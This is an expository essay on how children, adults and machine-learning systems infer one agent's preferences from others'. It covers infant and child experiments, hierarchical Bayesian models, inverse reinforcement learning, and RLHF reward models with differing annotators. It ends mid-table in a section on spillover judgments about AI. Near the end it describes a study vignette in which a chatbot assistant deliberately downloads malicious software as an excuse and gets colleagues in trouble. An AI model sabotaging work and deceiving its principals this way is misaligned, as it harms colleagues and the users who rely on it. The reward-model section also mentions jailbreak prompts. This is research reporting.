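Goodman later argued that calling two things similar means little unless we say in what respect. Suppose Ruth is left-handed and prefers left-handed scissors. Her identical twin, Clara, grew up in the same house and likes the same food, music and clothes, but is right-handed. A left-handed stranger has almost nothing else in common with Ruth. The stranger's choice of scissors is a better guide to Ruth's than Clara's is, but Clara is the better guide to what Ruth will order for dinner. No single ranking of people by overall similarity to Ruth works for predicting both choices.

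Handedness matters because it causes a person's preference in scissors. Once the observer knows that someone is left-handed, that person's other similarities to Ruth add nothing to the prediction about scissors. If he doesn't know, he can use a feature that is correlated with handedness. Suppose 10% of people are left-handed, and that 60% of left-handers but only 5% of right-handers wear their watch on the right wrist. The probability that someone with a watch on the right wrist is left-handed is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. But if the observer sees the person write with the right hand, the watch no longer affects the prediction.

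Usually nobody knows what causes a preference, so observers rely on proxies to judge which agents are similar. One is group membership, which is useful if the causes of the preference are more common in some groups than in others. Another is a record of shared tastes, which suggests that two agents' preferences have some of the same causes, even if the observer can't identify them.

### Members of the same group

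Young children readily use social groups to infer preferences. *The role of language, appearance, and culture in children's social category-based induction* (Diesendruck and haLevi, 2006) compared the inferences of Israeli kindergarteners and adults. In a typical item, described in *Social categories guide young children's preferences for novel objects* (Shutts, Banaji and Spelke), an adult labelled two pictured children as members of one ethnic group, such as Arabs, and a third as a member of another, such as Jews. The kindergarteners concluded that the two with the same label both liked an unfamiliar activity, such as playing "zigo".

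Zigo is an invented game, so the children can't have known who plays it. They must have relied on a general expectation that members of an ethnic group like the same things. Adults mostly used personality traits instead, although both age groups drew more inferences from "Jew" and "Arab" than from any other social category. In two further studies, labels, not appearances, determined how far kindergarteners generalised.

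*The development of social essentialism* (Birnbaum et al., 2010) compared 144 Israeli children from secular Jewish, religious Jewish and Muslim Arab communities, in kindergarten, second grade and sixth grade. When the experimenters named the groups, children based the most inferences on ethnicity, especially religious Jewish children. When the groups weren't named, children from the three communities did not differ in how much they relied on ethnicity, and they were equally good at recognising the groups by sight. So the difference between communities probably comes from what children have learned to associate with the names. The effect of labels also varies by category, and in *Children's differential weighting of cues to social categories* (2015) it was weakest when children categorised people by gender.

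Shutts, Banaji and Spelke used no labels. They showed 32 White 3-year-olds from the Boston area pairs of photographs of unfamiliar children. Each child in a pair endorsed a different unfamiliar toy, food, game or item of clothing. The participants picked what a child of their own gender liked in 69% of trials, and what a child of their own race liked in 56%, which was not reliably above chance. Another 32 children picked what someone of their own gender liked in 66% of trials, and what a child rather than an adult liked in 64%.

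A girl may choose something another girl likes because she thinks girls have similar tastes, so it will suit her too. Or she may simply like girls, and that may make her like whatever they recommend. Only the first explanation involves generalising a preference.

The same ambiguity affects research on whose food infants choose. *Social Information Guides Infants' Selection of Foods* (Shutts, Kinzler and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments in which 12-month-olds from English-speaking homes watched films of two women eating different fruit sauces. In the first experiment, one woman spoke English and enjoyed her food, while the other spoke French and scowled at hers. The reported averages and test statistics imply that 14 of the 18 infants reached for the English speaker's food and three for the French speaker's. In the second experiment, the women were equally pleased, and 17 of the 28 infants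 chose the English speaker's food and seven the French speaker's. Most infants had already tasted both sauces, so they weren't relying on the women to find out which was edible. But both women were still on the screen when the infants chose, so an infant might just have wanted to eat with the one who sounded familiar.

### What infants expect two strangers to share

An experimenter can rule out the infant's own liking for one of the actors by testing what the infant expects two other people to do. In *Early emerging system for reasoning about the social nature of food*, Liberman, Woodward and colleagues (2016) showed infants one actor who tasted a food from a bowl and liked it. A second actor then rejected either that food or an untried food from another bowl. Infants who expected the actors to agree should have looked longer when the second actor rejected the food the first had liked. Other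 infants should have looked longer at the untried food, because it was newer. For comparison, some infants saw the actors react to empty bowls as objects.

| What the infants saw | Second actor rejects the item the first liked | Second actor rejects the other item |
|---|---|---|
| Food, actors' relationship unknown | 8.3 s | 5.7 s |
| Food, actors friendly | 7.6 s | 5.9 s |
| Food, actors turn away from each other | 8.1 s | 10.6 s |
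| Objects, actors' relationship unknown | 7.9 s | 9.6 s |
| Objects, actors friendly | 7.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Food, both speak English | 6.2 s | 4.5 s |
| Food, both speak Spanish | 6.3 s | 4.0 s |
| Food, one speaks each language | 4.2 s | 6.2 s |

The first five rows come from 14-month-olds and the last three from 11-month-olds, with 16 infants in each row. The difference was statistically significant in every row. Infants expected people to share a liking for food unless they had turned away from each other or spoke different languages. They didn't expect people to like the same objects, even when the people were friendly.

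The most useful evidence is that infants from homes where people spoke only English expected two Spanish speakers to agree about food. A preference for people who sound like their own family can't explain this. The infants seem to have considered whether the two actors belonged to the same group, even if it wasn't the infants' own.

The difference between food and objects may also explain part of the conflict between earlier studies. Liu and Sun used objects and found that infants don't extend one stranger's preference to another. The broccoli tasks, in which infants seemed to project their own taste, used food. The studies also differed in other ways that could have contributed to the conflict.

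Infants' expectations also depend on experience. UC Santa Barbara's *Baby Food for Thought*, a news article about the research, reports that infants from multilingual families expected people to share food preferences even if they spoke different languages. For these infants, language is a poor guide to who eats what. Liberman and colleagues also found that infants expected people from any group to share disgust at a food. This makes sense if disgust suggests that the food is spoiled and therefore bad for anyone.

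### A record of shared tastes

An observer can also judge similarity by comparing past choices, without knowing which groups anyone belongs to. Fawcett and Markson (2010), in *Children Reason About Shared Preferences*, tested whether 2-year-olds do this. In their first experiment, 144 children saw four pairs of toys, each with a colourful toy that did something interesting and a plain one that didn't. One actor always liked the colourful toy and the other always liked the plain one. The children's own play with each pair showed which actor shared their taste. Each actor then offered a hidden toy and, later, a hidden book.

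| What the actors said about the hidden items | Chose the toy from the actor with the same taste |
|---|---|
| It is my favourite | 79% |
| I don't know what it is | 60% |
| I don't like it | 46% |

Only the first figure was reliably above chance. Children had no reliable preference for the agreeing actor's items when she hadn't recommended them, so they weren't just drawn to her. They also chose her favourite book 73% of the time, even though they had only seen her taste in toys.

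The second experiment tested how far this trust extends. Twenty-four children learned that one of two actors shared their taste in either food or television programmes. When both actors offered a favourite from that category, 88% of the children chose the one from the actor who shared their taste. In the other category, only 54% did. The children apparently didn't regard her as a good judge of everything. With so few children, though, a modest tendency to trust her outside the category could have gone undetected.

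Online shops and streaming services use the same inference to make recommendations. A simple *recommender system* predicts how much a customer will like a new film from other people's ratings of it, giving more weight to people whose past ratings are similar to the customer's. This doesn't require data on anyone's age or nationality, but it does depend on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree about the new item too. As with the 2-year-olds, that assumption is less justified when the new item is of an unrelated type.

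Some shared preferences are also stronger evidence of similarity than others. Suppose half of all viewers share Ana's general taste in films and half don't. A blockbuster appeals to 90% of both groups, while an obscure film appeals to 40% of viewers like Ana and 2% of the others. A stranger who likes the blockbuster still has a 50% chance of sharing Ana's taste. For a stranger who likes the obscure film, the chance is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%.

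This makes Fawcett and Markson's results harder to interpret. All but five of the children included in their first experiment preferred the fun toys, so the actor who agreed with them had the usual taste. A child could have trusted the actor because she knew which toys were good, without thinking that the two of them had anything special in common. Fawcett and Markson acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations within a category. An experimenter could separate them by testing whether children with an unusual taste trust the actor who shares it.

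### Learning from two small groups

Vélez and Gweon tested what people infer about a group from seeing only a few of its members. They showed 97 children aged 4 and 5 cartoon creatures called Gazorps, which belonged to a red team or a blue team. Four members of each team chose between two invented fruits, bubbas and kikis. Some children then had to say which fruit a new member of one team would like. In another version, children learned what the new Gazorp liked and had to name its team. Vélez and Gweon also tested 262 adults online.

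The model treats the teams as independent, so one team's choices don't affect predictions about the other. Before any choices are observed, every possible share of bubba-lovers in a team is equally likely. If all four observed members of a team chose bubbas, the predicted probability that the next member likes them is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. If the four are evenly split, it is 50%.

| New Gazorp's team | Other team | Model | Adults | Children |
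|---|---|---|---|---|
| All like bubbas | All like kikis | 83% | 90% | 88% |
| All like bubbas | Split | 83% | 83% | 53% |
| Split | All like kikis | 50% | 49% | 69% |

The last three columns give the model's probability that the new Gazorp likes bubbas and the percentages of adults and children who said that it did. Adults' answers closely matched the model. When one team was unanimous and the other was divided, children did not systematically expect a new member of the unanimous team to share that team's preference.

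The children may have taken the divided team as evidence that Gazorps in general vary within teams, which would be an overhypothesis of the kind Goodman described. A hierarchical model can show how large the effect should be. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that team members are nearly always alike (*a* = 0.1 in the earlier Beta model) or quite varied (*a* = 10). After seeing two unanimous teams, he should be 96% confident that the new member shares its team's preference. If the other team is split instead, his confidence should be 74%. The model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size, since only 8 of 15 children chose the team's fruit.

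In a follow-up experiment, the divided team had only two members. Vélez and Gweon report preliminary results from 32 children, who this time tended to expect the new Gazorp to share its team's preference. (The paper gives 30 of 32, but its confidence interval and *p*-value fit 24 of 32.) The same hierarchical model predicts a much smaller change than the children showed, from 74% to 77%. With samples this small, the change in the children's answers could easily be due to chance. Adults generalised more when the new Gazorp's own team was larger, but the size of the other team had no detectable effect.

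### From a preference to a group

Inferring someone's group from a preference requires more information than inferring a preference from their group. An observer can predict what a red Gazorp likes by knowing only about the red team, but he has to compare how common a preference is in both teams to decide whether a Gazorp who likes bubbas is red or blue. If everyone in both teams likes bubbas, the preference doesn't help him identify red Gazorps, even though it is consistent within the red team.

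The relative size of the groups matters too. Suppose all 20 members of a chess club like sardines, as do 10% of the other 980 people in their town. The town then has 118 sardine-lovers, and only 20 of them, or 17%, belong to the club.

In some earlier studies, children found it difficult to infer a person's group from a property. Vélez and Gweon describe one by Gelman and colleagues (1986), in which preschoolers learned that boys have a substance called "andro" in their bodies and girls have "estro". The children inferred that another boy would have andro, but not that a child with andro was a boy. They may have had good reason to hesitate, since they hadn't learned whether some girls also have andro.

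Children do much better when they can see what both groups like. Among the children who had to name the new Gazorp's team, 15 of 16 chose the matching team when each team unanimously liked a different fruit. When the new Gazorp liked a fruit that all of one team and half of the other had chosen, 13 of 16 picked the unanimous team. Under the model, the probability of that team is only 5/8, but 39 of 40 adults picked it. The more likely team is the best guess even if the margin is small, so they weren't necessarily overconfident, but the percentage of people who give an answer doesn't measure how sure each of them is.

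Children also use shared preferences to work out who likes whom, with some exceptions. In *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children's Social Preference Inferences?*, Choi and Cooley (2026) tested 144 children aged 4 to 8. A third of them saw an actor like and dislike the same toys as one of two others. These children expected the actor to prefer playing with the one who shared her taste, but only if they could correctly identify who that was. In *Interpersonal utility and children's social inferences from shared preferences*, 204 children aged 4 to 6 made a similar inference when there was enough of the preferred item for everyone, but not when there was only one, presumably because two people who want the same item would then have to compete for it.

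### When group labels mislead

Generalising by group can mislead, because a label can suggest a shared preference when there is no evidence of one. After learning that one Arab child liked zigo, the Israeli kindergarteners inferred that a second Arab child would like it too. Nautilus reports another study, with cartoon characters, in which a noun label alone led children to generalise traits to a new group. Differences in skin colour or hat colour did not have this effect without a label.

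Statements about whole groups may have a stronger effect than labels. *The role of generic language in the early development of social categorization* found that generic statements influenced how children formed social categories, while labels alone did not. Someone can say "boys like trucks" without saying how many boys they have met or how many of those boys didn't like trucks. A child who believes the statement may come to expect little variation among boys without having observed any boys.

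An observer can limit this error by estimating how much people differ within groups, as the hierarchical model does. Suppose one member of a group likes zigo more than the average person. If half the variation in how much people like zigo lies between groups, the observer should expect another member to exceed the average by half as much. If only 5% does, he should expect 5% as much. Giving the group a name doesn't change how much its members vary, so the name alone shouldn't change the prediction.

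This reply works when the observer has seen several members of each group make their own choices, as the children did with the Gazorps. It fails when he has met only one member or has only heard what the group is like, because he then can't estimate how much members differ and may judge by the label alone. A biased sample causes the same problem. Vélez and Gweon point out that many American children grow up mostly among families like their own, because neighbourhoods tend to be segregated by race and income. These children can learn how much people in their own group differ, but have little chance to learn this about other groups.

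Children could still use what they know about their own group as a first estimate for other groups. A Jewish child whose Jewish classmates disagree about games has some reason to expect that Arab children disagree about games too.

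## How machines learn from the choices of many people

Recommender systems learn from ratings, and other programs learn from what people do or which of two answers they prefer. In each case, the designer has to decide how far one person's choices count as evidence about everyone else. Designers usually decide this when they write down the model, before looking at any data.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

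In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour of a demonstrator, such as a driver or an investor, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

Actions have consequences, so the observer can't treat each one as a separate pick from a box. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Many methods then use the same choice rule as for the squirrel, with Q in place of utility:

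π(a | s) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, the sum runs over every available action b, and c measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. To test a candidate reward function, the observer computes Q for that function and uses it to calculate how probable the demonstrator's behaviour would have been.

Many reward functions pass this test equally well. A commuter who walks through a park to her office every day may enjoy the park, or it may just be on the quickest route. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show that an observer who watches one demonstrator in an environment with 100 possible situations can choose 100 numbers freely and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly.

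A second commuter can help if he has the same tastes but would have to make a detour to reach the park. If he makes the detour, they probably both enjoy the park. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when two such demonstrators are enough. Each adds an unknown for every situation, and comparing their behaviour gives an equation for every combination of situation and action. If their environments differ in the right way, the equations determine every reward except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect behaviour. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, two demonstrators were enough when random steps replaced 20% of one's moves and 40% of the other's. Two demonstrators on the same grid were also enough if they discounted future rewards at different rates.

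Sometimes no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the true reward function. If commuters are happier on sunny days, their routes may never reveal it, because they can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. On a simulated grid with wind, demonstrations from four agents who had faced different wind patterns were enough to train an agent for a new pattern, although the true reward function remained unknown.

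All these results depend on the assumption that the demonstrators share one reward function. Without it, the second commuter's detour shows that he likes the park, but not that other commuters do.

### A distribution of demonstrators

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, had already dropped this assumption. They credit Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes with an earlier hierarchical model of several people's preferences and extend the idea to behaviour that unfolds over time. In their model, each demonstrator's reward function is drawn independently from a distribution that the observer must also estimate.

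In the version Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested most, each reward function divides a fixed total of reward among the situations. This separates what a demonstrator wants from how reliably he pursues it, which c measures. They also offer a version without the choice rule, in which the observer states how close to optimal he expects the demonstrators to be. Both versions treat demonstrators as interchangeable before any of them acts. To allow for households or social groups, the observer would have to add another level.

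The experiments used simulated agents. In one set, each demonstrator had its own reward function and acted for 50 steps. An older model, which assumed that all demonstrators shared one reward function, could still outperform them because it averaged out some of their mistakes. The hierarchical model did better still, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators. The older model slowly got worse as demonstrators were added, because no single reward function could explain all their behaviour. The test favoured the hierarchical model, because the simulated rewards came from the type of distribution it assumes.

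*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) splits the reward function into a part that everyone shares and a part for each strategy. For example, all tennis players want to win, but some like to rush the net. Training penalises large strategy parts, so what the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in the shared part. In a simulated balancing task with 20 strategies, the recovered shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a method that fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations. In a hopping task with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

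They also had ten students guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. But the researchers told the students which stroke to use and gave the program the labels, so it didn't have to infer who played in which style. That is often the hard part when people differ.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

People can often judge an answer that they couldn't have written. Developers of chatbots therefore show *annotators* a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each response a score. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

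P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

This is the choice rule described earlier, applied to two options, and is known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

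The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response but not on the annotator. A developer who uses it assumes that everyone shares the same preferences and that disagreement is noise. Giving each annotator i a separate score rᵢ(x, y) removes this assumption but leaves much less data for each score.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose many annotators each compare answers A and B once, and 60% prefer A. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will give A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Very different populations could have produced this split.

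| Population | Same answer when asked twice | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% don't care and guess | 60% | 80% |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half 40% | 60% | 0% |

If everybody chooses A 60% of the time, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If instead 60% of people always choose A and the other 40% always choose B, everyone repeats their answer. A developer could give everyone A in the first population, but in the second this would disappoint 40% of users every time. It takes few repeated questions to tell the populations apart, because in the first the chance that ten people all repeat their answers is about 1 in 700.

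Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous comparisons can't separate such cases, however many a developer collects. They also show that asking the same person the same question again helps to tell them apart. In the example, two different people disagree 48% of the time. If everyone leans mildly towards A, one person disagrees with herself equally often, so the gap between the two rates is zero. If people have firm preferences, they never disagree with themselves, and the gap is 48 percentage points. In general, the gap is half the *persistent disagreement*, which Saravanan and colleagues define as the variance in people's average answers when A counts as 1 and B as −1.

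Repeats can't distinguish the last two populations in the table, but a "no preference" button can. The button alone would not distinguish the first two, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend using both, and suggest collecting repeats only from a smaller sample.

Their proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Real annotators may remember what they said and stick to it, which would make a mild leaning look like a firm preference. Asking other questions in between might help, but the researchers tested their method only on synthetic data.

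### Differences that the model cannot see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on all users' pooled choices learns to leave the grant out, although some students badly need to know about it.

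Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so the pooled model gives that answer an advantage of ln 4, about 1.39. The comparisons record which answer each user prefers, but not how strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled model ranks three or more options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats each of the others, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the model scores it highest. But 60% of people prefer A to B, and A would have won if C had not been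 included. The majority could also make A win by pretending to like B least. In general, Borda count gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The pooled ranking will generally match the ranking by average utility if hidden differences affect all options in the same way, so that individual tastes scatter similarly around each option's average. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because it matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest.

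Asking each user to make the same comparison repeatedly can sometimes reveal which option has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry rule, so users who care more choose more consistently. If 70% of users prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3, A wins about 53% of single comparisons even though B has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that, with their best methods, halving the gap in average utility adds only a fixed number of repeats per user. With a simple method, it can quadruple the number needed.

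Even a few repeats may be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user. Repeats also can't recover the average if how strongly people feel doesn't affect how consistently they answer. A student who needs the grant and one who is mildly bored by it may each give the same answer every time.

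Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should at least detect hidden context, by estimating a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which instructions an annotator had followed. In the version that fits a mean and a variance, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

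An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked responses by the low end of their estimated distributions, which penalises any response that scores badly by one of the two standards. This reduced the rate to 13% with the other version of their method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide distribution is a useful warning, but it can come from noisy annotators or from annotators who disagree, and single comparisons can't show which.

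### A reward model for each user

Recent methods usually give each user a personal mixture of shared ingredients. In *Meta Reward Modeling*, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced, the score for user i is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y)

The φs are base reward functions, which the program learns from the data and which are the same for everyone. The *w*s are the user's own weights. One base function might score brief answers higher and another formal ones, but the functions may not have such simple meanings.

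The program first splits each user's comparisons into two sets. It gives every user the same starting weights and adjusts them slightly to fit that user's first set. Then it checks how well the adjusted weights predict the second set, uses the errors to improve the starting weights and the base functions, and repeats the process with more users. This produces starting weights that the program can adjust into a good model of a particular person using only a few comparisons.

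Suppose a brief answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and a formal answer scores 0 and 1. If the starting weights are 0.5 each, the model predicts a 50% chance that a new user will prefer the brief answer. If she picks it, one adjustment with a step size of 0.4 changes her weights to 0.7 and 0.3, and the prediction rises to 60%. If most earlier users preferred brevity, the starting weights might be 0.8 and 0.2, so the model would predict 65% for a new user. Choosing the formal answer once would lower this to 52%. The starting weights therefore act much like the population average in a hierarchical model.

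Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier ones on PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on chatbots, and Reddit TLDR, a dataset of judgements of summaries. The method gives more weight in training to users whose choices are hard to predict, so that it doesn't neglect unusual tastes. But careless annotators are hard to predict too, and the method may adapt to their noise. Asking some of the hard-to-predict users the same questions twice would help to distinguish unusual tastes from carelessness.

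LoRe, a method from 2025, also uses shared base functions and personal weights. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes using such personal models as a jury, LoRe requires a user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It therefore can't represent a dislike of formality by putting a negative weight on a function that favours formal answers, so another base function has to favour informal ones. If each user's weight were all on one function, the method would sort people into groups, but intermediate weights allow people to fall between them.

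These methods can only learn shared ingredients whose importance varies among the training users. If all the training users cared equally about brevity and formality, the program could learn a single function that combines the two, and would have no good way to adapt to a new user who cares only about brevity. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues more generally that the observed users must differ in the respects that matter for individual recommendations.

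In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a shared chatbot writes several answers and the user's personal reward model picks the best. This is cheaper than giving each user a personal chatbot.

It is less clear how much these models learn about individuals. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several methods, including LoRe, on three datasets in which the same users appear repeatedly. When the researchers gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters, the selected text's score changed by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the parameters contained almost no information specific to each user, or ROUGE-L was too crude to detect it. The test didn't include the method of Cai and colleagues, but any personalised model should be tested this way and should perform worse with another user's parameters.

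In another test, reward models must pick the response that suits a particular user from responses of equal general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading models struggle to do this. Their good results on ordinary comparisons may therefore come mostly from recognising answers that nearly everyone prefers.

### What the preference is about

A program that learns from a user's choices also has to work out what she likes about the things she chose. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might recommend other doctors who explain things well, or other family doctors. If it wrongly concluded that she prefers family doctors, the mistake would also affect its predictions about other people, because it would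 compare her with patients who like family doctors instead of those who want explanations.

The benchmark is designed to recreate this ambiguity. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers the option that combines one value with one superficial feature over an option that combines a different value with the opposite feature. For example, the user might always choose the option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question swaps the superficial features, so the model has to predict whether the user will follow the value or the style. The benchmark covers eleven values and 20 pairs of superficial preferences, in settings such as healthcare and finance.

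On average, 30% of predictions by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value, and every model scored below 50%. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model scored higher. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures may not describe current systems.

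The benchmark measures what models infer about a user, not the models' own values. It can't show that 70% of the predictions were wrong, because the value and the style explain the user's choices equally well. By Bayes' rule, the examples don't change the odds between the two explanations, which may be why 40 examples produced almost the same rate as 5. So the models' answers mainly reflect their prior assumptions about people. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable.

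The models' result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the instructions told them what to follow. The models did well in a separate test that named the values behind the options, so they may have had trouble recognising those values in the examples. In a validation study, people predicted a user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but this is not a human score on the benchmark, because the researchers had told them which value the user preferred and hadn't swapped the features.

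### Pooling or separating

The main reason to pool data across users is that most users provide very little. Suppose people prefer brief answers 60% of the time on average, but the rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Estimating every user's rate at 60% is then more accurate than relying on a user's own record until she has made 23 choices. If the standard deviation is 30 points, her own record is more accurate after two choices. A hierarchical model is more accurate than either method because it takes a weighted average of the two estimates.

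Developers can estimate the standard deviation by asking some people the same question twice. If everyone were alike, 52% of people would give the same answer both times. That rate should be about 54% if the standard deviation is 10 points and 70% if it is 30, so a small sample would reveal large differences between people but could easily miss small ones. Missing small differences does little harm when each user has made only a few choices, because pooling is then nearly as good as the best alternative.

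Pooling is also appropriate where people ought to apply a common standard. If one annotator prefers an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a developer should treat that preference as a mistake rather than a taste to satisfy. Developers usually have no reason to overrule a user's preferences about style or level of detail. A reward model could therefore combine a shared score for accuracy and safety with a personal score for everything else, much as Chen and colleagues separated winning from style of play. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the shared part, and can't do so from comparisons alone. In the Pell Grant example, advice based on even a correct model of what most students prefer would be wrong for those who need the money.

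## How people generalise from one AI system to others

People who hear what one AI system has done must also decide how much to infer about other systems. If one state's software miscalculates disability benefits, a resident of another state may expect her own state's software to do the same, whereas if a clerk had made those mistakes, she might conclude only that the clerk was careless. Psychologists call it *spillover* when one member's actions change how people judge the whole group.

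### Failures in public services

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared reactions to algorithms and people in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had decided this, and others that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

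The table shows the results of six of the studies. The effect size is the difference between the two average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| What failed | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
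| Fraud detection | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to families | 201 parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Child protection | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Participants always expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, but the difference was often modest. With an effect size of 0.35, someone who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than someone who had read about a person roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

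All of these participants read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much the failure changed their expectations. They may have trusted algorithms less than clerks from the start. In several studies, Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, to give everyone the same starting point. But they didn't give separate figures for algorithms and people, so participants could still have thought that algorithms made more of the errors.

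### What weakened the effect

A study with 403 participants gives better evidence that people were generalising. Some participants also read a note saying that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the second algorithm's expected errors from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Describing the people who do this job as varied did not change ratings of the second person. If the note stopped participants from generalising completely, the drop of 0.64 points is a rough estimate of how much the first algorithm's failure had influenced them. But the note nearly told participants how to answer, since it said these algorithms would be hard to put in one group.

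The difference also disappeared when a person would check the second algorithm's work and make the final decision. Participants then expected 4.30 errors, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm on its own. Longoni and colleagues think this was because participants no longer saw the algorithm as part of a group of machines. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch some of its mistakes. If so, they may have generalised just as much to the algorithm itself.

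The effect was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology. It was statistically reliable only for those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort, a little below the average of 3.41. The effect was about as large among participants with a technology background as in the general population, and scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference.

People who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for benefits if an algorithm would process their claim. In the study of parents, their reluctance averaged 3.97 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.93 among those who had read about a person's failure and would have a person process their claim. Expecting more errors accounted for only about 30% of this difference, and for about a quarter in two similar studies. Much of the reluctance may come from a dislike of being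 assessed by a machine.

### A saboteur in the office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied misconduct rather than mistakes, and included the comparison that the benefit studies lacked. In the first preregistered study, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its work.

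Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in six ways, such as doing something illegal against an authority's instructions. They also rated how likely chatbot assistants in general or human assistants in general were to behave in these ways, depending on which kind they had read about.

The second study, with 684 participants, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that pilot participants had found neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. This time every participant rated both all AIs and all humans. The table shows the average ratings of the assistant's group on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column is the rise in the group's ratings divided by the rise in the assistant's own ratings.

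| Group | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Rise for group | Rise for assistant | Share that spilled over |
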